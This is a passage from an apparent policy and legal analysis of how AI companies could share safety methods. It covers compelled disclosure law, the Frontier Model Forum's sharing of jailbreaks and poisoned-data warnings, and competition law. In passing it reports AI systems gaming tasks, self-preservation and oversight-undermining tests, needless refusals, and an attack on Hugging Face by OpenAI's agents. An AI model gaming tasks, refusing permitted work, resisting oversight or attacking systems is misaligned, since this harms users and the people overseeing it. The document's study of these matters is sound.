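A company can also object that a disclosure law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, which protects businesses as well as people. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to other requirements. For commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary.

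xAI raised both constitutional objections against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover matters such as the sources of the data, their approximate size and how the developer cleaned them. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, unlike SB 53, and LexBlog reports that developers worry about confidentiality and litigation because it asks for so much. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would show competitors how it chooses and prepares its data.

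In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found xAI's account of its secrets too general because the company hadn't identified particular datasets or cleaning methods that set it apart from competitors and that a summary would expose. He also thought xAI was unlikely to win its free speech claim, because the law required facts about data, not opinions, and customers could use those facts to judge a model.

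That decision only refused a preliminary injunction, so it didn't establish that AB 2013 is constitutional. It also depended on how little the law demands. A company can meet a duty to publish a high-level summary without revealing anything very useful, so a judge can reasonably doubt that it has lost a secret. Congress could also make the dispute less important. Trahan's office told Saxena that the wider package the FRONTIER Act came from would override AB 2013 for at least three years.

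### A law that required Firm A's recipe

If California passed a law requiring every large developer to publish its safety training recipes in enough detail to reproduce them, Firm A would have a much better case than xAI. It could point to specific proportions and grading rules, show what they cost to discover, and produce test results that show their value. The state couldn't reply that a vague summary would be enough, because the purpose of the law would be to require detail.

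Firm A's takings claim would depend partly on when it developed the recipe. If it did so before the law passed, it could argue that it had relied on trade secret protection and that SB 53 had expressly allowed it to redact such secrets. Under *Monsanto*, the state could more easily require disclosure of a recipe developed afterwards, because Firm A would have known the condition when it invested. Firm A could still cite *Philip Morris* and *Horne* to argue that selling a chatbot in California isn't a benefit the state can grant in exchange for a trade secret.

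The state would probably have stronger evidence than Massachusetts did, because a working recipe could make Firm B's model much safer, while an ingredient list doesn't make any cigarette safer. But if the recipe mainly reduced needless refusals, Firm A could fairly object that the state was redistributing a product advantage and calling that a safety measure.

In a compelled-speech challenge, it would help the state that the recipe is factual. But *Zauderer* concerned information for customers, and few customers could use a list of training settings. A court might therefore demand a stronger justification and ask why California couldn't give the recipe to a regulator, or to other developers in confidence, instead of publishing it. California would struggle to answer, especially as publication could also show attackers where the safeguards are weak.

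Even the pesticide law in *Monsanto* generally kept manufacturing processes confidential, unless the EPA found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. A training recipe is much more like a manufacturing process than a safety test result. A law modelled on the pesticide law would therefore make Firm A's test results public but usually keep its recipe confidential, which is level 3 at best.

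### Would forced sharing discourage invention?

Apart from the legal problems, the main practical objection to forced disclosure is that companies will invent fewer safety methods if they must give them away. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the reward for inventing a method comes from being ahead of competitors.

A hypothetical Firm A spends $30 million on its recipe and earns an extra $5 million a month while competitors lack it. They would need 24 months to discover it themselves, so keeping it secret earns Firm A $120 million. If Firm A had to publish the recipe at once and competitors took three months to adopt it, Firm A would earn only $15 million and lose half its investment. A company that expected this would probably not start the project, leaving no recipe to share.

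A 12-month delay before release would let Firm A keep its lead for 15 months and earn $75 million, and its competitors would have the method nine months sooner than if they had worked alone. No fixed delay would suit every method, since it would sometimes be too short to reward an expensive project or too long for the disclosure to matter in such a fast industry. A delay is also dangerous if the method fixes a serious flaw that other models share. Regulators would need the power to shorten the delay in an emergency, and companies would have to allow for the risk of early release when they invest.

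Payment could restore the incentive without delaying sharing. If three competitors each paid $10 million, Firm A's total under immediate sharing would rise to $45 million, which covers its costs. But the price is hard to set because Firm B can't know what the recipe is worth until it sees it, and by then it has little reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

The pesticide law offers a partial answer. It gave the company that produced the data on a new active ingredient ten years of exclusive use. Competitors could rely on that data after the ten years, or on other data, if they offered compensation, with binding arbitration if the two sides couldn't agree. An arbitrator could similarly set a price for Firm A's recipe after seeing how much it improved Firm B's model. But the comparison is limited, because a pesticide company could rely on its competitor's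 data without reading it, while Firm B would have to receive the recipe itself.

Disclosing methods only to rivals keeps the details away from attackers and may preserve the trade secret against everyone else, provided that the recipients promise confidentiality. But Firm A would lose as much income as if it had published, because its lead was over those same rivals. Reciprocity could make up for this if the other companies contributed methods of similar value. A laboratory that invents most of the good methods would still lose overall, while one that invents none would gain without contributing anything.

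The incentive objection to compulsory sharing is weakest for methods that only reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they earn little income that sharing could take away. A sharing duty could start with these methods, though it would make companies even more tempted to relabel safety research as capabilities research.

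## The Frontier Model Forum and exchanges between laboratories

Companies can also share safety methods by agreement, which avoids the constitutional problems of forcing them to. The main body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large developers exchange information in confidence. Its members have agreed to a system for warning one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous capabilities. As far as the Forum has disclosed, they have not agreed to share safety methods.

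### Members, money and outsiders

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 and pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members and had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

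The member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees Meserole, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The founders' announcement, reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, also promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention one. The member companies therefore decide what the Forum asks them to share.

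To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* also require a company to publish guidelines for managing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

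xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers are outside the Forum. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still describing this as future work.

### What the members agreed in March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

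- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

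Only members receive the information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried a simpler version, briefing researchers at the other companies on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the same three categories today.

The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, evaluations and safety research. For example, a member may turn a shared jailbreak into training data to close a known safety gap, but may not use the information to improve a model's general capabilities.

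That restriction works well for an attack prompt, which has few other uses. It would be awkward for Firm A's recipe, because the same training run would give Firm B both safer answers and fewer needless refusals, and Firm B couldn't get the first without the second.

The Forum has described the agreement but not published its text. Outsiders can't tell whether a member may send a report to some members and not others, how soon it should send one, or what happens to a member that receives warnings but never sends any. The Forum also hasn't said how much its members have exchanged.

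### Where the categories stop

A company that receives a jailbreak report from a competitor learns what to fix, but not how the competitor fixed it. If somebody tricks Firm A's model into explaining how to make a biological weapon, and Firm A investigates and improves its training, the report it sends to Firm B would describe the jailbreak but not the change in training.

| What Firm A knows | Category | What Firm B could do with it |
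|---|---|---|
| The prompt that worked | Vulnerability | Try it on its own model and block it |
| Who used the prompt, and how they got access | Threat | Look for the same people among its own users |
| Its next model can plan the work with little help | Capability of concern | Expect the same of its own next model |
| How it trained the model to resist such prompts | None | Nothing, because Firm A has no reason to send it |

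Firm B may still work out a good fix. If it receives a thousand jailbreaks, it can train its model to refuse them. But the model may then also refuse harmless requests more often, and Firm A's solution to that problem isn't in any of the categories.

The Forum has made one claim that seems to go further. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that the shared information ranged from vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". If these protocols are the improved safeguards themselves, members have been exchanging safety methods. The update doesn't define the phrase, and neither the issue brief nor Meserole's testimony explains it.

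The rest of the update suggests a narrower meaning. Just before this claim, the Forum says that members shared the "covered information", meaning the three categories. A protocol might also be a procedure for handling suspicious requests or escalating a newly discovered flaw. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that members have exchanged some safety practices, but not that any member has received enough detail to reproduce another's training method (disclosure level 4).

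More promisingly, according to the update, members used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. They produced documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, along with datasets for testing them. This work is very close to the problem Firm A's recipe solves. A good set of borderline questions would give Firm B a shared test at level 5 and perhaps some raw material for its own training pairs, but Firm B would still have to find the right proportions and grading rules.

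The Forum's newest project is a draft scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. It published the draft in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Each jailbreak gets a score from zero to three for how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in capability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however easy it is.

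Common ratings for warnings should help companies decide which to deal with first. A similar scale for fixes would do more to spread safety methods. For example, Firm A could report that a fix stopped 90% of attacks and raised the rate of needless refusals by one percentage point, and Firm B would know whether to ask for details.

### Has the agreement made models safer?

The Forum says in its issue brief that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no examples, and independent tests show that its members' safeguards are still very uneven.

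In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that defeating those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. xAI, which makes Grok, isn't a member of the Forum, but Google is. Google had had access to warnings under the agreement for sixteen months, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were still weaker than those of the two leaders. However, one test of four models can't establish what the agreement achieved, since Google's safeguards might have been worse without it.

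FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. A lagging company can learn from it which defences to build and that they are practical at scale. The Forum is better placed to write such a standard because its members could supply details that FAR.AI can't see. They would first have to agree to share them.

The Forum's issue brief makes a stronger case for sharing warnings about events that no law requires companies to report. Under SB 53, for instance, a company doesn't have to report a theft of model weights that hurt nobody. It could still tell the other members, who could check whether the same thieves had targeted them too. The Forum warns lawmakers not to let participation in such exchanges trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This warning seems right for near misses, although companies would prefer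 a voluntary system anyway.

### The exchange about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Adversarial distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in breach of the stronger model's terms of service.

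Meserole told Congress that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, because the copier gets an expensive product cheaply. This overlap of safety and commercial interests probably explains why the companies were willing to work together. A copier that loses access to one company's model can turn to another's, so each company benefits when the others can recognise the copier.

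This exchange shows that rivals will share information that protects all of them from outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would share a training recipe, because the other members are the competitors who would gain from it.

### Why companies share warnings but keep methods

Firm A loses very little by telling Firm B about a jailbreak. Attackers who defeat one model often try the same trick on others, so Firm A can expect useful warnings in return. It also has reason to help prevent a disaster at another company, which could bring strict regulation for everybody. Firm A may miss out on customers who would have switched to it if Firm B's model had failed in public. Reporting the jailbreak also reveals that Firm A's own model was vulnerable, but Firm A can fix the flaw before reporting it.

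A safety method is different because it stays valuable after Firm A has used it. In the previous section's example, Firm A's recipe earned an extra $5 million a month for as long as competitors lacked it. A vague expectation of future favours is unlikely to make up for losing that income.

A direct swap might persuade companies to share safety methods. Suppose Firm A has a safety method that wins it $5 million a month in business from Firm B, and Firm B has a defence against prompt injection that wins it the same amount from Firm A. If they exchange methods, the gains and losses cancel out, so neither firm is worse off and the users of both models are safer. If Firm B has nothing to offer, Firm A loses $5 million a month by sharing.

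Some evidence suggests that developers have different strengths to trade. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so this comparison exaggerates the gap between the companies. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI and Google could therefore plausibly learn from each other.

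The companies would have to agree on what each method is worth before seeing it. The Forum's staff could help by trying both methods on a small model, telling each company how well the other's worked, and releasing the details only if both accepted the exchange. This would require engineers and computing power, and both companies would have to trust the Forum with their secrets. Results from a small model also might not carry over to a large one.

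The Forum could also require more of its members. The founders initially sought members that were "willing to share research and information with others", according to Campus Technology (2023). The later membership criteria include taking part in workshops and activities, but not a duty to share research. The Forum could restore that duty and define it, for instance by asking each member to contribute one safety method a year at level 3 or above.

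A rule that expelled members for not sharing safety methods would be hard to enforce. The company with the best methods has the least to gain from staying, so the threat of expulsion would have little effect on it. Expelling a company would also cut it off from jailbreak warnings, which would put its users at risk. A better rule would give the warnings to every member but share methods only with members that contribute some.

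Companies might accept this more readily if they could release their methods in stages. Firm A could share its test and results immediately, the idea of contrasting pairs after six months, and the proportions and grading rules after a year. Firm B would learn early that a better result was possible, and Firm A would keep most of its lead while it earned back the cost of developing the method. Companies would not need to delay sharing methods that only reduce catastrophic risk, since these bring in little income. Competition law would limit the terms members could agree on, particularly if they discussed future products.

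### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared safety information directly with each other. In June and July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and efforts to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided inventing facts or scheming against their instructions.

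Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic concluded that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined less often and made more mistakes.

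Through these tests, each company learned about faults that its own staff might have missed and saw what the other considered worth testing. Anthropic then shared some of its approach publicly in October 2025 by releasing Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models. Anthropic had used an early version on OpenAI's models.

But the companies exchanged tests and results rather than training methods. OpenAI learned that Claude often declined to answer when it was unsure, which helps accuracy but frustrates customers. It didn't learn how Anthropic had trained Claude to be this cautious, or how to get that accuracy with fewer refusals.

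The comparison also had technical limits. A company builds its tests around faults it has seen in its own models, so it can miss faults specific to another company's. Anthropic cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison. The models were public and soon out of date, as OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results appeared. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could still change them, but it would give a competitor an early look at the product.

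### A standards body without the government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei instead prefers a federal agency that could block a release, while Sam Altman prefers an international forum that certifies companies and countries.

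OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies had been talking about safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to do so, Asianet Newsable reports. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create the body without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today.

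Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

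*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, has the most detailed summary of the plan, in Chinese. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models.

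The reported plan would spread test procedures much better than training methods. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to run the same test, customers could compare their scores, and a smaller developer could use the test to find faults in its own model. Common incident reports could also show how a safeguard failed. But the plan would not require a company to explain how it trained its model, even if that model had the best score.

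Competitors have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who was writing them. His concern is fair, because the Forum's founders would write tests that others might later have to pass. They could choose tests that suit their own models, or make compliance so expensive that only large companies can afford it. They could answer much of the criticism by publishing the tests and giving smaller developers a vote.

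Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 adds that the planners expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments, so the new body could start with fewer large developers than the Forum.

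### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
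2. An internal team to check the monitoring and fix problems.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board to review the audits.

They also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The regular meetings could therefore give xAI and Nvidia a way to talk to four of the Forum's members, although two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign. It is unclear what the companies would tell each other there. The four controls concern how each company checks its own models, and a company can meet all of them without sharing anything with a competitor.

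The administration met the companies again in December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees are to aim to meet by the same January date. These deadlines are useful, but none involves an exchange of safety methods.

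The three companies had not announced the launch of their standards body by early December. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had joined eight other AI companies and six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. Signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral and Cohere, which are not members of the Forum, also signed, but Google and Meta did not. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

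### What nuclear operators had that AI companies lack

American nuclear operators share safety practices through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and tells the plant's managers what to improve. INPO rates each plant and keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn how their peers' plants performed. INPO also collects reports of faults and tells all the operators what went wrong and how to prevent it.

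This system spreads methods as well as warnings. A visiting engineer can see how a good plant schedules its maintenance, ask why, and do the same at their own plant. The equivalent in AI would be close to level 4. The Forum's issue brief mentions nuclear energy as an industry to learn from, but its published terms don't provide for members to inspect one another.

Nuclear operators could share safety methods freely because most of them weren't competing. In 1979 electricity companies generally had local monopolies, so a better-run plant in Georgia took no customers from one in Ohio. Some operators stayed in INPO even after they had to compete in wholesale markets, which suggests that rivalry doesn't rule out this kind of exchange. But businesses choose AI models partly for their safeguards, unlike households, which don't choose their electricity by how well a reactor is maintained.

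The operators also had more reason to fear one another's mistakes. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. AI developers face a weaker version of this risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents increased the pressure for common standards, but it didn't threaten to close Anthropic or Google.

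INPO's peer pressure also had a powerful regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's private criticism failed there even with that backing, so a purely voluntary AI body would probably do worse. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, but no American agency has a comparable general power over frontier models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would move in that direction by placing independent examiners inside AI companies and having the government define the safeguards for each level of hazard.

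Insurance gave the operators another incentive, because their mutual insurer considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. AI developers have no shared insurer that could reward good practice or charge a company more for ignoring advice.

AI companies could still copy part of the system without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. Peer reviewers could start with how a company protects its model weights, supervises its AI agents and responds to incidents. These practices matter a great deal for safety but rarely win customers, and a company could let an engineer from another company inspect them without revealing its training methods.

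## Where competition law limits the sharing of safety methods

Competition law rarely prevents one AI company from explaining a safety method to another. It does forbid companies to agree to compete less, for example by delaying their models or settling for the same level of safeguards. Sharing a method is easy to confuse with making such an agreement because the same engineers may discuss both at the same meeting. A cautious lawyer who can't predict where a conversation will lead may advise against having it.

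### How American courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints.

A court first looks for an agreement. A company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. The agreement needn't be in writing, and a plaintiff can prove it with circumstantial evidence. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough to sustain a lawsuit unless other facts suggest they agreed.

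The court then decides what kind of restraint the agreement imposed. Under the per se rule, agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal without proof of harm, and good intentions are no defence. In Felstead's example, laboratories agree not to undercut one another so that each can afford its safety research. That agreement could count as price fixing despite its purpose.

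Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance through higher prices, worse products or slower innovation. The companies can then show that it helped competition, perhaps by giving customers a product that neither could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Courts sometimes use a shortened version, called a quick look, when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm.

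A restriction that would be illegal on its own may escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to and reasonably necessary for a lawful venture. Suppose Firm A and Firm B build a joint test for dangerous weapons knowledge and promise not to publish the questions. The promise restricts both companies, but without it developers could train their models on the answers, making the test useless. A promise that only Firm A will sell chatbots to hospitals would be unrelated to the test, and a court would treat it as dividing up customers.

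The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their damages. AI companies could therefore still be sued under a sympathetic administration in Washington.

### How the EU test differs

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough to establish a concerted practice. It also allowed authorities to presume that a company that learns its rivals' plans and stays in the market will use that information.

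The European Commission then asks whether the arrangement restricts competition by its object or by its effect. A restriction by object is roughly the European equivalent of a per se offence, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that the arrangement harmed the market. The examples listed in Article 101 include agreements that limit or control "technical development", which makes the article especially relevant to safety methods.

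Unlike in an American per se case, companies can in theory justify even a restriction by object. Under Article 101(3), they must prove that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement also may contain only indispensable restrictions and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

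This leaves a little more room for arguments about the public good. In 2000 the Commission approved an agreement by washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient machines. The agreement took some cheap models off the market, but the Commission found that buyers would save on electricity and society would benefit from less pollution. This decision may still be one of the closest precedents for AI companies, which could cite it in favour of a shared minimum standard for safeguards, though they would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* describes the potential conflicts between competition law and AI cooperation as significant but underexplored.

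### When an exchange of information is the problem

Rivals can break competition law by sharing their plans, even if they promise each other nothing, because a company that knows its competitor's next move doesn't have to compete as hard. If Firm A learns that Firm B won't release its next model before the autumn, Firm A can keep its prices high all summer.

In the United States, exchanging information isn't illegal per se. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges can make a market more competitive as well as less. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about salary data shared by oil companies, a federal appeals court treated current, specific and unpublished information as more dangerous than old averages, particularly in a market with few companies.

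Sharing between AI laboratories seems risky on those criteria, because there are few laboratories and almost everything their engineers would want to exchange is current and unpublished. But a competitor learns much less about a company's commercial plans from a safety method than from a price list. For example, Firm B could learn how Firm A grades its training answers and still not know what Firm A will charge.

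Companies can face antitrust suits even when they share information through a third party. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly supplied the software with current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their competitors did the same. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas casinos the year before, so the law isn't settled. The update also describes settlements in which the Justice Department has restricted how landlords use one another's private data to set rents.

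The Frontier Model Forum could run into the same problem if it collected and circulated its members' launch dates or prices, but it doesn't need to do that to share safety methods. Firm A's engineers might send the recipe with notes on what the training run cost, which customers had asked for it and when the new model would ship. Firm B could train a safer model without those notes, so a lawyer can delete them before Firm A sends the document.

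### The engineers who thought bidding was unsafe

AI companies that agreed to compete less would naturally defend the agreement by saying that competition had become dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A city planning a bridge therefore couldn't compare quotes from three engineers. The society argued that engineers who had to bid against each other would cut corners, leaving the public with unsafe structures.

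The Court held that even under the rule of reason, judges may consider only how an agreement affects competition. They can't excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition is bad for the public, since Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The justices called the society's argument a "frontal assault" on the act's basic policy (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). They added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act.

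Felstead suggests that a court might still treat frontier AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. This is a good reason to change the law, but it only weakly distinguishes AI from the engineers' case, since most people who cross a bridge also had no part in hiring its engineer.

The decision leaves plenty of room for technical cooperation. The Court struck down a ban on discussing prices, and its reasoning would not stop engineers from teaching one another to build safer bridges. The Court also accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. Companies can therefore cite safety to defend working together when safety is a quality of the product. Firm A and Firm B would be claiming a benefit to competition if they showed that their cooperation gave customers models with fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals.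 But if they said customers were safer because the two firms competed less, they would be making the same argument the Court rejected from the engineers.

### How American carmakers cooperated on smog

Two cases about car pollution are closer to the problem of sharing safety methods, because the companies were developing technology to protect the public from their own products.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been working together on smog since 1953, and in 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free. The government alleged that this arrangement, which appeared to be a good way to spread a safety method, concealed an agreement not to compete in developing and installing the equipment.

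According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that captures fumes from the engine's crankcase. The device could have gone into the 1962 models, and some of the companies had been willing to install it. The government also claimed that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls would be impossible before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers found that they could fit controls to their 1966 models.

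The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement that October, over objections from state and local governments that wanted a trial. The settlement barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls or agreeing on when to install them. They had to end the cross-licence and offer the patents it covered royalty-free to anyone. They also had to stop exchanging unpublished applied research on the equipment, though they could still share basic research.

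The ban on exchanging applied research was a remedy imposed on four companies accused of a sixteen-year conspiracy, so it is less alarming for AI companies than it looks, even though Firm A's recipe is the kind of know-how it covered. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether exchanging research would have been illegal without the agreement to delay.

The 1955 licence also shows how sharing can weaken competition. A carmaker that had to give each patented invention to its rivals had less to gain from inventing it first. If the companies also agreed on installation dates, as the government alleged, none of them could get ahead by installing an invention sooner.

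### What BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen could and couldn't agree

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for taking part in a cartel that did not involve prices. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel.

The case concerned a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

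From these engineering details, each company knew how far its rivals would go in cleaning diesel exhaust. None of them had to worry that a competitor would advertise a diesel car much cleaner than the law required, although they all had the technology to build one. The Commission treated the arrangement as a restriction by object. It objected that the companies had stopped competing to do better than the legal minimum, so meeting that minimum was no defence. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

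The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardising the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the fluid, or jointly developing a software platform for dosing it. The companies were therefore free to develop part of the cleaning system together, but they broke the law by agreeing how much each of them would use it.

### Four agreements between Firm A and Firm B

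No court has ruled on the four agreements below in the AI industry, so the tests are predictions from older cases.

| Agreement | What it takes away from customers | Likely American test | Likely EU view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms share data about attacks | Nothing | Rule of reason | Lawful if commercial plans stay out of it |
| Firm A gives Firm B its recipe | Nothing, unless the conditions restrict competition | Rule of reason | Usually lawful |
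| Neither firm will compete on such recipes | A chance of better safeguards | Per se rule or quick look | Restriction by object |
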